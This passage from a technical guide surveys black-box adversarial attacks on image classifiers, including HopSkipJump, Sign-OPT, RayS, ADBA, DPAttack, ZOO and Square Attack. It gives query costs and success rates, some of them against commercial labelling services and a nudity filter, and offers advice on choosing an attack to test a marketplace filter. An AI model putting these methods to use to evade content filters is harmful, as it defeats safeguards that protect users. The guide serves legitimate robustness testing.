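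How much closer the attack can get to the original depends on the angle ψ between two lines from the original, one to the current image, which lies on the boundary, and one to the closest point on the boundary. The attack can reduce the distance by at most a fraction 1 − cos ψ. In the two-dimensional example, the point (3, 4) is at distance 5 and the closest point is at distance 3, so the attack can still cut the distance by 40%. From (3, 1) it can cut about 5%, and from (3, 0.1) only 0.06%. As the image approaches the closest point, both the possible reduction and the range of sideways moves that succeed shrink towards zero.

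As with the linear classifier earlier, a random direction also achieves very little when there are 150,528 values. An idealised version of the attack gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the boundary is flat and the attacker finds the best possible point along every random direction, combining the sideways and inward moves perfectly. Each direction then reduces sin² ψ by a fraction of 1/(m − 1) on average, where m is the number of values. Starting from far away, the distance after n directions is roughly

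s × √(m/n),

where s is the shortest possible distance and n is much smaller than m. For a photograph with 150,528 values, 1,500 directions bring the image to about 10 times the shortest distance, and 15,000 bring it to a little over 3 times. For larger n the approximation breaks down, but the full calculation gives about 1.3 times the shortest distance after 150,000 directions.

The real attack does worse, because it doesn't find the best point along each direction and many of its tries fail. At six queries per successful move, 150,000 moves would require 900,000 queries. That is close to the 1.2 million measured on ResNet-50, although real boundaries are curved and the agreement may be partly luck.

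Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, blame the high number of queries on the "blindness" of the search. Chen and colleagues point to the rejected moves in particular. Each rejection gives some information about which way the boundary faces, but the Boundary Attack doesn't use it.

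## Later label-only attacks that need fewer queries

Attacks developed since the Boundary Attack use information from failed attempts as well as successful ones, and the best fool standard ImageNet classifiers on most photographs within a few hundred queries. Some estimate the boundary's orientation and use it to choose the next step. Others search for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image.

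### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, also starts from an image that already gets the wrong answer. It then repeats a round of three steps:

1. Find the boundary by binary search. The attack queries the image halfway between the original and the current image, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats until the gap is tiny. It stops on the wrong-answer side.
2. Estimate the direction in which the wrong answer gains most over the right one, by querying points close to the boundary image.
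3. Take a long step in that direction. If the classifier gives the right answer there, halve the step until it gives the wrong one.

In step 2, the attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and queries a point a small distance along each. It sets φ to +1 if the answer at that point is still wrong and to −1 if it is right. The estimate is the average

v = (φ₁u₁ + … + φ_B u_B) / B.

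A direction that leads back to the right answer counts in reverse, so failed probes help too.

In the earlier toy classifier, the original is (0, 0) and the answer is wrong wherever x ≥ 3. Suppose the attack has reached (3, 4). The best direction is right, (1, 0). A probe along (0.6, 0.8) raises x and gets +1. A probe along (−0.8, 0.6) lowers x and gets −1, so its direction is reversed to (0.8, −0.6). The average is (0.7, 0.1), which is 8° from the best direction, while the two random directions were 53° and 143° from it.

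Two probes do much less in a photograph with 150,528 values. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate how well a sum of this kind lines up with the true gradient. For q directions at right angles to each other in a space of m values, the squared cosine of the angle between them averages

(1 + (2/π)(q − 1)) / m.

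Random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular to each other. An estimate made from 100 of them is still nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but its typical cosine with the gradient is about 0.021, eight times the 0.0026 for a single random direction.

The binary search stops slightly on the wrong-answer side, so more than half of the probes may return +1. If 80 out of 100 do, the average includes a surplus of 60 random directions, which is mostly noise. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, the average answer (here 0.6), from every φ and divide by B − 1 instead of B. The 80 common answers then have a weight of 0.4 each and the 20 rare ones −1.6, so the weights add up to zero. They prove that this makes the estimate less variable when the average answer differs from zero by more than roughly 1/√B, or 0.1 for 100 probes.

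In round t, the initial step size is the current distance from the original input divided by √t. The table shows the results for the toy classifier, assuming the estimated direction is exactly right.

| Round | Boundary point | Distance | Step to the right | Point after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | (8, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 1.5) | 3.35 | 2.37 | (5.37, 1.5) |
| 3 | (3, 0.84) | 3.11 | 1.80 | (4.80, 0.84) |

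The first boundary point lies on the line from the starting image, (6, 8), to the original. Each later boundary point lies on the line from the last point in the previous row to the original. After three binary searches the distance is 3.11, and the minimum is 3. No step needs halving here because moving right never brings back the correct answer, though it might if the boundary were curved.

### What HopSkipJump costs and achieves

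Round t uses 100√t probes, so the estimates improve as the attack progresses. Ten rounds use about 2,250 probes. The binary search for an ℓ2 attack stops when the remaining gap is at most 1/m^1.5 of the line's length, where m is the number of values in the image. For a photograph with 150,528 values, this takes 26 halvings. The ℓ∞ version stops at 1/m² and takes 35. With the ℓ2 searches included, 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds, and 5,000 for about 16.

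Chen and colleagues compared attacks on a ResNet-50 network, using 100 ImageNet photographs. These are the median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. OPT is an attack described below.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

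HopSkipJump got closer in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. Its ℓ∞ version changes every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimate, and then caps all the changes. Its median ℓ∞ distance was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. The marketplace's limit of 8/255 is about 0.031, so against this network the attack would have succeeded on more than half of the photographs within the marketplace's budget.

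Targeted attacks are much harder. The median ℓ2 distance was still 38.79 after 5,000 queries and 10.95 after 20,000. Chen and colleagues partly attribute this to starting from an arbitrary image in the target class. The attack can then get stuck at a boundary point that is closer than its neighbours but far from the closest overall. Their convergence proof doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees only that the attack reaches a point where small moves no longer help.

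HopSkipJump's default probes are too small for a tester who has to submit image files. Each probe moves the image by 1/m of its distance from the original. At a distance of 9.75, that changes a typical value by about 0.00004 of one step on the 0–255 scale, and saving the image as an ordinary file would erase the change. The probes would have to be at least ten thousand times longer, and longer probes can bias the estimate if the boundary curves. HopSkipJump results from a model that accepts decimal values therefore may not carry over to one that accepts only image files.

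### Searching for the nearest boundary

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack called OPT, which searches over directions from the original image. For each direction θ, g(θ) is the distance from the image to the boundary in that direction, and OPT looks for the θ with the smallest g. Unlike the label, g usually changes smoothly with direction, so an optimiser can minimise it.

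In the toy classifier, a direction at angle a above the horizontal meets the boundary at a distance g = 3/cos a. The starting image lies at 53°, where g is 5. g falls to 4.24 at 45° and to its minimum of 3 at 0°.

OPT first measures g by querying points at regular intervals along the direction until the answer changes, then running a binary search between the last two points. For later directions, it starts from the previous value and moves in or out in 1% steps before the binary search. It measures g in 20 slightly different directions to decide which way to turn, and each measurement can take tens of queries. On ResNet-50, OPT needed about 237,000 queries per photograph to reach an average ℓ2 distance of 3.11, while the Boundary Attack used about 261,000 to reach 3.77. OPT also worked on gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no gradient.

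*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of these queries. To improve a direction, the attack only needs to know whether the boundary is nearer in a new direction than in the current one, and it can find this out with one query. It moves the original input along the new direction by the distance to the boundary in the current direction, then checks the classifier's label. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer in the new direction.

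In the toy classifier, the boundary is at distance 5 in the 53° direction. A query at the same distance at 45° tests the point (3.54, 3.54). Its x is above 3, so the classifier mislabels it, which means the boundary is nearer in that direction. A query at 60° tests (2.5, 4.33), which the classifier labels correctly, so that direction is not an improvement. Sign-OPT makes 200 such queries per round, averages the random changes of direction with weights of +1 or −1 depending on the result, and turns towards directions where the boundary is nearer. It then measures the actual value of g only for the directions it tries along that turn.

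The results below are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 photographs. An attack counted as successful if the ℓ2 distance between the original and altered images was below 3.0, or a root-mean-square change of about two steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 16.6% | 41.6% |
| OPT | 2% | 14% | 34% |
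| Sign-OPT | 8% | 50% | 90% |

HopSkipJump's reported median distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries is far lower than this, but the two papers used different photographs and set-ups, so the figures are not directly comparable. When Cheng and colleagues compared HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT on smaller images, the two performed about equally well, though HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the original image. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on larger photographs. The similarity makes sense because both attacks add up random directions with weights of +1 and −1 and differ mainly in where they place the probes.

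### Momentum, smaller search spaces and substitute models

The December 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues adds momentum to Sign-OPT. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second direction, m, which accumulates the updates from earlier rounds. It mixes the current direction with m to get a look-ahead direction,

(1 − α)θ + αm,

where α is between 0 and 1. The attack estimates the gradient of g there instead of at θ, and uses the result to update both θ and m. In theory, the remaining error of an idealised version shrinks in proportion to 1/T² over T rounds, while that of Sign-OPT shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/T. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, which the boundary of a real network need not satisfy.

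Xu and colleagues also tested two additions. The first draws the random directions from a space with 3×56×56 = 9,408 dimensions instead of one the size of the whole image. By the formula above, using a sixteenth as many dimensions makes the estimate four times better aligned with the part of the gradient that lies in that space. The second, PARS-OPT, takes gradients from one or more substitute models and adds them to the random directions. It still queries the target to measure how much each direction helps, so a poor substitute wastes queries but doesn't determine the result.

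They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on two networks, Inception-v4 and the more recent Swin Transformer. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Substitutes | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
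| ARS-OPT | None | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller space | None | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT | One | 14.02 | 3.82 | 29.26 | 5.01 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone helped on Swin but not on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT ended slightly further from the original image than Sign-OPT. Shrinking the search space helped more on both networks. QEBA, an older attack that applies the same idea to HopSkipJump, reached a distance of 3.66 on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries, slightly better than ARS-OPT's 3.92, but it did worse on Swin.

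The value of a substitute depends on how well it matches the target. When attacking Swin with only ResNet-50 as a substitute, PARS-OPT did worse than ARS-OPT did in the smaller space without a substitute. Adding ConViT, a transformer like Swin, cut the distance after 2,000 queries from 29.26 to 12.73. For targeted attacks, substitutes helped early, but after 20,000 queries ARS-OPT in the smaller space was ahead on both networks, with mean distances of 7.38 and 3.79.

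Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. They counted an attack as successful when the root-mean-square change to the photograph was below about 0.032, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale. With 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of the photographs, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, and PARS-OPT with two substitutes on 78.8%.

### Flipping signs under an ℓ∞ limit

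Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best attack on a deep network often changes every input value by the full amount allowed, as with the linear classifier earlier. The only choice left is whether each value goes up or down, so *RayS* (Chen, 2020, a different Chen from HopSkipJump's) searches only over lists of plus and minus signs.

RayS begins by raising every pixel value equally and measures how large the increase must be before the predicted label changes. It then reverses the direction of change for half the values, then for the other half, and keeps each reversal that brings the decision boundary nearer. It repeats this with quarters, eighths and so on. It tries large blocks first because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction.

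Suppose an image has four values and the classifier's answer changes once d₁ + d₂ − d₃ + d₄ reaches 0.4, where each d is the change in one value.

| Signs tried | Change needed in each value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.2 | Starting direction |
| − − + + | Never reaches the boundary | Rejected |
| + + − − | 0.2 | Rejected, no nearer |
| − + + + | Never reaches the boundary | Rejected |
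| + − + + | Never reaches the boundary | Rejected |
| + + − + | 0.1 | Kept |

The last row has the best possible signs. Liu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this kind of search approaches the signs of the true gradient without estimating a gradient.

RayS can also reveal gradient masking. Chen tested it on several defences whose developers had reported high robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly both with and without an attack. Robust accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under PGD, a standard white-box attack.

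RayS still measures distances by binary search, which takes about 10 queries for an accuracy of 0.001. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing two candidate directions at a shared trial distance. Suppose the best distance so far is 0.8, and the boundaries in the two new directions are at unmeasured distances of 0.30 and 0.42. The attack queries both directions at 0.8, and the classifier mislabels both points. The attack then queries both at 0.4, where the classifier mislabels only the point in the first direction. The attack keeps that direction, and 0.4 becomes the new best distance. The comparison takes four queries and doesn't locate either boundary exactly. If the classifier mislabels neither point at 0.8, the attack keeps the old direction after two queries.

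A refined version, ADBA-md, chooses a trial distance that has an even chance of exceeding the distance to the decision boundary in each direction. If the two boundary distances are independent, each trial separates the directions half the time, so a comparison takes two trials, or four queries, on average. In the experiments, comparisons averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries. The looser comparisons required more rounds but fewer queries in total.

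Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs on each of six networks, with a budget of 10,000 queries and ε = 0.05. On ResNet-50, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.3% of the photographs with a median of 273 queries, and RayS succeeded on 98.8% with a median of 721. ADBA uses no random numbers, so a developer can repeat a test and get the same images, provided the classifier's outputs don't vary.

In the same comparison, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7% of the photographs. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, who report a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of their attacks came well within 0.05. Wang and colleagues used newer ResNet-50 weights, which may be harder to attack, but RayS still had a high success rate against them. Liu and colleagues also report a low success rate for HopSkipJump, which rises only from 20.5% at 500 queries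 to 21% at 5,000. An attack that is merely slow should keep improving with more queries, so a problem with its settings or implementation seems likely. These figures are therefore not a good reason to rule out HopSkipJump.

### A better starting direction

RayS and ADBA both start by raising every pixel value, which would eventually turn a photograph white. DPAttack, from a January 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, uses a different starting direction. It divides the photograph into small blocks and breaks each block down into coarse and fine patterns, much as JPEG compression does. It then measures how much each pattern varies from block to block, adds random noise to each pattern in proportion to that variation, and uses the signs of the resulting changes as its starting direction.

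The attack calculates the noise from the original photograph, so this step needs no queries. On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 0.078 away in the direction of this noise, compared with 0.354 in ADBA's starting direction. Many photographs are therefore already close to the limit of 0.05 when the search starts.

DPAttack also flips whole runs of neighbouring values that have the same sign in the starting direction, instead of splitting the image into halves and quarters, which cuts across these runs. This reduces about 150,000 separate values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the block size. It also stores a direction that did better than its partner in an earlier comparison, to try again later.

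Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, again with ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses a block size for each photograph, which uses about 15 queries.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
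| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the largest query budget, the median successful attack took 263 queries for RayS, 102 for ADBA and 39 for DPAttack. The choice of attack matters a lot with a budget of 50 queries but hardly at all with 5,000, at least for an ordinary network at this limit. The marketplace's limit is stricter, so its test would probably need more queries.

Other targets gave lower rates. Against a version of CLIP at the same ε, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of photographs with 50 queries and 78.5% with 1,000, compared with 7.5% and 61% for ADBA. Against an ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% with 1,000 queries, ADBA on 45% and RayS on 44.5%. The test used only 200 photographs, so differences this small could be due to chance. On four commercial image-labelling services at ε = 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of photographs,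 with median query counts of 21 to 23.

### Attacks for very small ℓ2 budgets

Several attacks are for testers limited to about 1,000 queries per image. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the answers so far and uses it to pick the most promising next query. Bayesian optimisation works badly with many variables, so the attack describes the perturbation with fewer numbers (972 in one example) and expands them to the full 150,528 values. It handles both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits on the perturbation.

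*DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) saves queries in the same way as Sign-OPT. Rossi estimates that measuring the distance to the boundary takes four to eight queries, while checking whether it is below a given value takes one. DeltaBound makes a small random change to its direction and checks whether the boundary is now closer by at least a set percentage. It measures the new distance only if it is, which avoids using several queries on a trivial improvement. Within 1,000 queries, it did about as well as the other leading ℓ2 attacks, and better on some models.

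A substitute model is especially useful when the query budget is small. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) use a ready-made substitute to guide a label-only search. With budgets of 100 and 250 queries, their attack, SQBA, succeeded about five times as often as the attacks they compared it with.

### Choosing an attack

The distance metric in the test plan narrows the choice of attack most. A perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm can still exceed an ℓ∞ limit. Sign-flipping attacks change every value, so their perturbations can meet an ℓ∞ limit and still have a large ℓ2 norm.

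RayS and ADBA are untargeted attacks. *GuidedRay* (2026) describes a targeted attack that needs no substitute model and starts from one or more images that the classifier under test already puts in the chosen class. The marketplace's filter has only two classes, so untargeted attacks are enough.

Sign-flipping attacks also suit services that accept only ordinary image files. Raising or lowering every value by 8/255 moves it by exactly eight steps, so saving the image in a lossless format preserves the change. The marketplace evaluator, who has an ℓ∞ limit, 5,000 queries and no substitute, could start with DPAttack or ADBA. Most successes should come early, leaving queries for a second attack on the photographs the first attack fails on. HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version, with longer probes, is a good candidate for the second attack because it searches differently. The evaluator should fix the split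 in advance, for example 2,500 queries for each attack, and count both towards the 5,000.

Most of the published figures come from the developers of the winning attack, who had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. The table is useful for choosing which attacks to try first, but a trial on 50 inputs is a better guide to a particular classifier than a ranking based on ResNet-50.

| Distance and goal | Queries per input | Good substitute available? | Attack to try first |
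|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, untargeted | Up to 100 | Not needed | DPAttack |
| ℓ∞, untargeted | 100 to 10,000 | Not needed | DPAttack or ADBA, then HopSkipJump on the survivors |
| ℓ∞, targeted | Up to 1,000 | No | Bayesian optimisation |
| ℓ∞, targeted | 5,000 or more | No | HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ version |
| ℓ2, untargeted | Up to 250 | Yes | SQBA |
| ℓ2, untargeted | Up to 1,000 | No | DeltaBound or Bayesian optimisation |
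| ℓ2, untargeted | 2,000 to 10,000 | Yes | PARS-OPT, with two substitutes if possible |
| ℓ2, untargeted | 2,000 to 10,000 | No | ARS-OPT in a smaller space, or QEBA |
| ℓ2, targeted | 10,000 to 20,000 | Not needed | ARS-OPT in a smaller space |

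## Attacks that use confidence scores but no gradients

An attacker who can see confidence scores can start from the original image instead of the decision boundary and see immediately whether each small change helps. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured this advantage by running targeted attacks on one ImageNet network, Inception-v3, with three levels of access and a perturbation limit of ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞.

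| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions for its nudity filter, after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with all the scores and about $6,500 with labels alone.

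Label-only attacks have improved a lot since then. DPAttack, which uses only labels, needed a median of 39 queries on ResNet-50. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says that score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands, which is out of date for untargeted attacks on ordinary networks.

Most score-based attacks try to lower the margin loss L(x′), which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. This is HopSkipJump's S(x′) with the sign reversed. The attack succeeds when L(x′) falls below zero. For a filter with one score and a threshold, L(x′) is the score minus the threshold.

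*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists two common ways to lower the loss: estimating its gradient, and random search.

### Estimating a gradient from score differences

The simplest estimate changes one input value at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO* (a different Chen from HopSkipJump's), query the image with value i slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and calculate

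gᵢ = [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 for all the others. They set h to 0.0001.

Suppose an image has only two values, (0.50, 0.30), and a margin of 0.20. With h = 0.01, the attacker makes four queries.

| Query | Margin |
|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.30) | 0.22 |
| (0.49, 0.30) | 0.18 |
| (0.50, 0.31) | 0.19 |
| (0.50, 0.29) | 0.21 |

The first slope is (0.22 − 0.18)/0.02 = 2 and the second is (0.19 − 0.21)/0.02 = −1. The attacker therefore lowers the first value and raises the second. If each value can change by at most 0.08 and the slopes stay the same, the margin falls to 0.20 − 0.16 − 0.08 = −0.04, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

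Other attacks change all the values at once, in random directions. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, use SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which draws a direction v made up of +1s and −1s and calculates

g = v × [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / 2δ.

In the example, with δ = 0.01, the direction (+1, −1) gives margins of 0.23 and 0.17, so the slope is 3 and the estimate is (3, −3). The direction (+1, +1) gives margins of 0.21 and 0.19, so the slope is 1 and the estimate is (1, 1). The two estimates average to (2, −1), the same as before. NES (natural evolution strategies), which Ilyas and colleagues use, works the same way but draws its directions from a Gaussian distribution.

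### Why the cost grows with the number of values

Estimating the gradient by changing one input value at a time takes two queries per value. Inception-v3's input images have 299×299 pixels with three colour values each, so one full estimate takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of estimates.

An attacker who uses random directions can stop early and accept a rougher estimate. If the attacker measures the slope along q random, perpendicular directions in an image with m values, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages q/m. At two queries each, reaching a cosine of 0.1 takes about 31 directions (62 queries) for a 32×32 colour image and about 1,505 directions (3,010 queries) for a 224×224 photograph.

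Xu and colleagues' formula implies that a label-only estimate made at the boundary reaches about 2/π, or 64%, of the squared cosine of a score-based estimate, with one query per direction instead of two. Scores therefore add little to an estimate made at the boundary. Their main advantage is that the attacker can estimate the gradient anywhere, including at the original image, without first searching for the boundary.

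Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, then moved every value a small step up or down according to the estimate's sign. Their attack took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. With 25 directions and 268,203 values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically only about 0.01, so each step helps very little and the attack needs many.

ZOO also reduces the work by estimating slopes for 128 values at a time and updating those values immediately. It can search for a 32×32 perturbation and enlarge it to cover the photograph, which cuts the number of values to 3,072. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 photographs, with up to 384,000 queries for each. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on all of them, with perturbations about a third as long. In a deliberately hard targeted attack, which aimed to get a photograph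 of a bagel classified as "grand piano", ZOO first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

Gradient estimation is more useful when a system has no usable gradient. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that compresses each photograph as a JPEG before classification. A transfer attack left the classifier's accuracy at 15%, but SPSA, applied to the compression and the classifier together, cut it to 0% with changes of at most 2/255. They also tested SPSA on an adversarially trained network whose gradients they had little reason to distrust. Its accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under white-box PGD, and only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD.

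A tester who must submit ordinary image files needs larger probes than some of these attacks use by default. ZOO's h of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one step on the 0–255 scale, so rounding erases it. Ilyas and colleagues gave their NES noise a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a step, so rounding would erase about 95% of the individual changes. SPSA is easier to adapt, because a δ of 1/255 moves every value by exactly one step.

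### How Square Attack works

Random search doesn't estimate a gradient at all. The attacker tries a random change, keeps it if the loss falls and discards it otherwise. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made this efficient by choosing the random changes carefully. Under an ℓ∞ limit, their attack works as follows:

1. Cover the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by the full ε, at random. Query the result and record its margin.
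2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose a sign at random and set the perturbation throughout the square to +ε or −ε, whatever it was before.
3. Clip any values that have left the valid range, and query the new image.
4. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the square. Otherwise, restore the previous image.
5. Stop if the margin is below zero or the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

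Every image the attack submits is within the limit, so the attack succeeds as soon as the classifier mislabels one. It needs no binary search or starting image from another class.

The attack starts with large squares to make quick progress, then shrinks them to refine the result. Each square initially covers 5% of the photograph, or about 50×50 pixels if the photograph is 224×224. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, which reduces the side to 3 pixels.

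The attack rescales the schedule for other budgets. With the marketplace's 5,000 queries, the first halving comes after 5 iterations and the last after 4,000. An evaluator who set the budget to 10,000 but stopped the run at 5,000 would still be using squares 6 pixels wide at that point, and would probably get a lower success rate.

The table shows an invented run on the tiger cat. Each row is one query.

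| Image tried | "Tiger cat" | "Lynx" | Margin | Outcome | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Starting point | Tiger cat |
| First square, top left | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | Rejected | Tiger cat |
| Second square, on the face | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.09 | Kept | Tiger cat |
| Third square, overlapping the second | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.03 | Success | Lynx |

A label-only attacker would have received "tiger cat" three times and could not have known that the second square helped and the first did not.

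Squares work well because most image networks begin with convolutional filters, which process small square patches of the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole patch. If the attacker may alter 36 pixels and the filters are 3×3, a 6×6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 3×12 rectangle contains 10, and a 2×18 rectangle contains none.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-50 by changing one part at a time. The full attack took an average of 73 queries. The average rose to 93 with rectangles of random shape, and to 339 with the same number of pixels scattered over the photograph. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the median from 11 queries to 26.

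### Results on ImageNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 10,000 queries at ε = 0.05. They also tested ε = 4/255, about a third as large. The query counts cover only successful attacks on photographs that the network had classified correctly.

| Network | ε | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
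| Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16-BN | 0.05 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Inception-v3 | 4/255 | 5.4% | 1,013 | 391 |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 0.3% | 652 | 213 |
| VGG-16-BN | 4/255 | 0.5% | 424 | 115 |

A median of 1 means the stripes alone fooled VGG-16-BN on at least half of the photographs. The averages are much higher than the medians because a few difficult photographs take thousands of queries. An evaluator should estimate the total queries from the average and add the full query budget for each photograph on which the attack fails.

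The larger limit, 0.05, equals 12.75 steps on the 0–255 scale, but image files on that scale store only whole steps. A tester who submits files has to use 12, because 13 would exceed the limit. The marketplace's limit of 8/255 is a whole number of steps and lies between the two limits in the table.

The attack's developers reported these figures, but an independent test agrees with them. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) tested Square Attack and three gradient-estimating attacks on the same three types of network at ε = 0.05, also with a limit of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate and the average number of queries.

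| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 13.2%, 1,763 | 8.7%, 1,335 | 6.5%, 918 |
| ZO-signSGD | 10.6%, 927 | 7.8%, 887 | 2.2%, 687 |
| Bandits | 8.4%, 1,339 | 3.4%, 854 | 4.6%, 596 |
| Square Attack | 0.5%, 217 | 0.0%, 78 | 0.0%, 31 |

ZO-signSGD follows the signs of an estimated gradient. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) explains that Bandits saves queries by using what the attacker already knows about gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues found lower failure rates for Bandits, between 1.4% and 3.4%, after fixing an error in how its published code selected photographs, but Square Attack still did better.

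*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) distinguishes the number of queries from the number of iterations in score-based attacks. One iteration takes one query in Square Attack, 50 in NES with the settings above, and about 256 in ZOO.

Targeted attacks need more queries. On Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on all 1,000 photographs with a median of 2,859 queries, about a quarter as many as NES. For these attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with one that includes every class's score. They suspect that the margin loss works less well with many classes because the highest-scoring competing class keeps changing, and changes made to lower the scores of different classes partly cancel out.

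The ℓ2 version outperforms other attacks less consistently. It keeps the total length of the perturbation fixed by removing the change from one square and using that length in another. At an ℓ2 limit of 5, its untargeted attacks failed on 7.1% of photographs for Inception-v3 and less than 1% for the other two networks. Its targeted attacks failed on 33.5%, compared with 24.5% for Bandits.

Square Attack gives similar results from run to run. Over ten runs on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the average number of queries varied by about 2. The attack's one setting, the size of the first square, also has little effect. The average stayed below 140 queries for starting areas from 1.25% to 40% of the image. A tester can therefore save queries on an unfamiliar classifier by not tuning this setting.

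### Square Attack inside AutoAttack

A developer with the full model can run Square Attack alongside white-box attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It raises the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of a classifier's error.
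- APGD-DLR uses the same method with a different loss, the margin divided by a gap between the classifier's highest scores. It tries nine target classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack makes one run of 5,000 queries.

An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using two losses helps because cross-entropy alone can fail. If a developer multiplies all of a network's raw scores by 1,000, the labels stay the same, but the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can shrink to zero. The DLR loss divides by a gap between raw scores, which cancels the multiplication. On one network with 81.30% accuracy, robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE but 41.16% under APGD-DLR.

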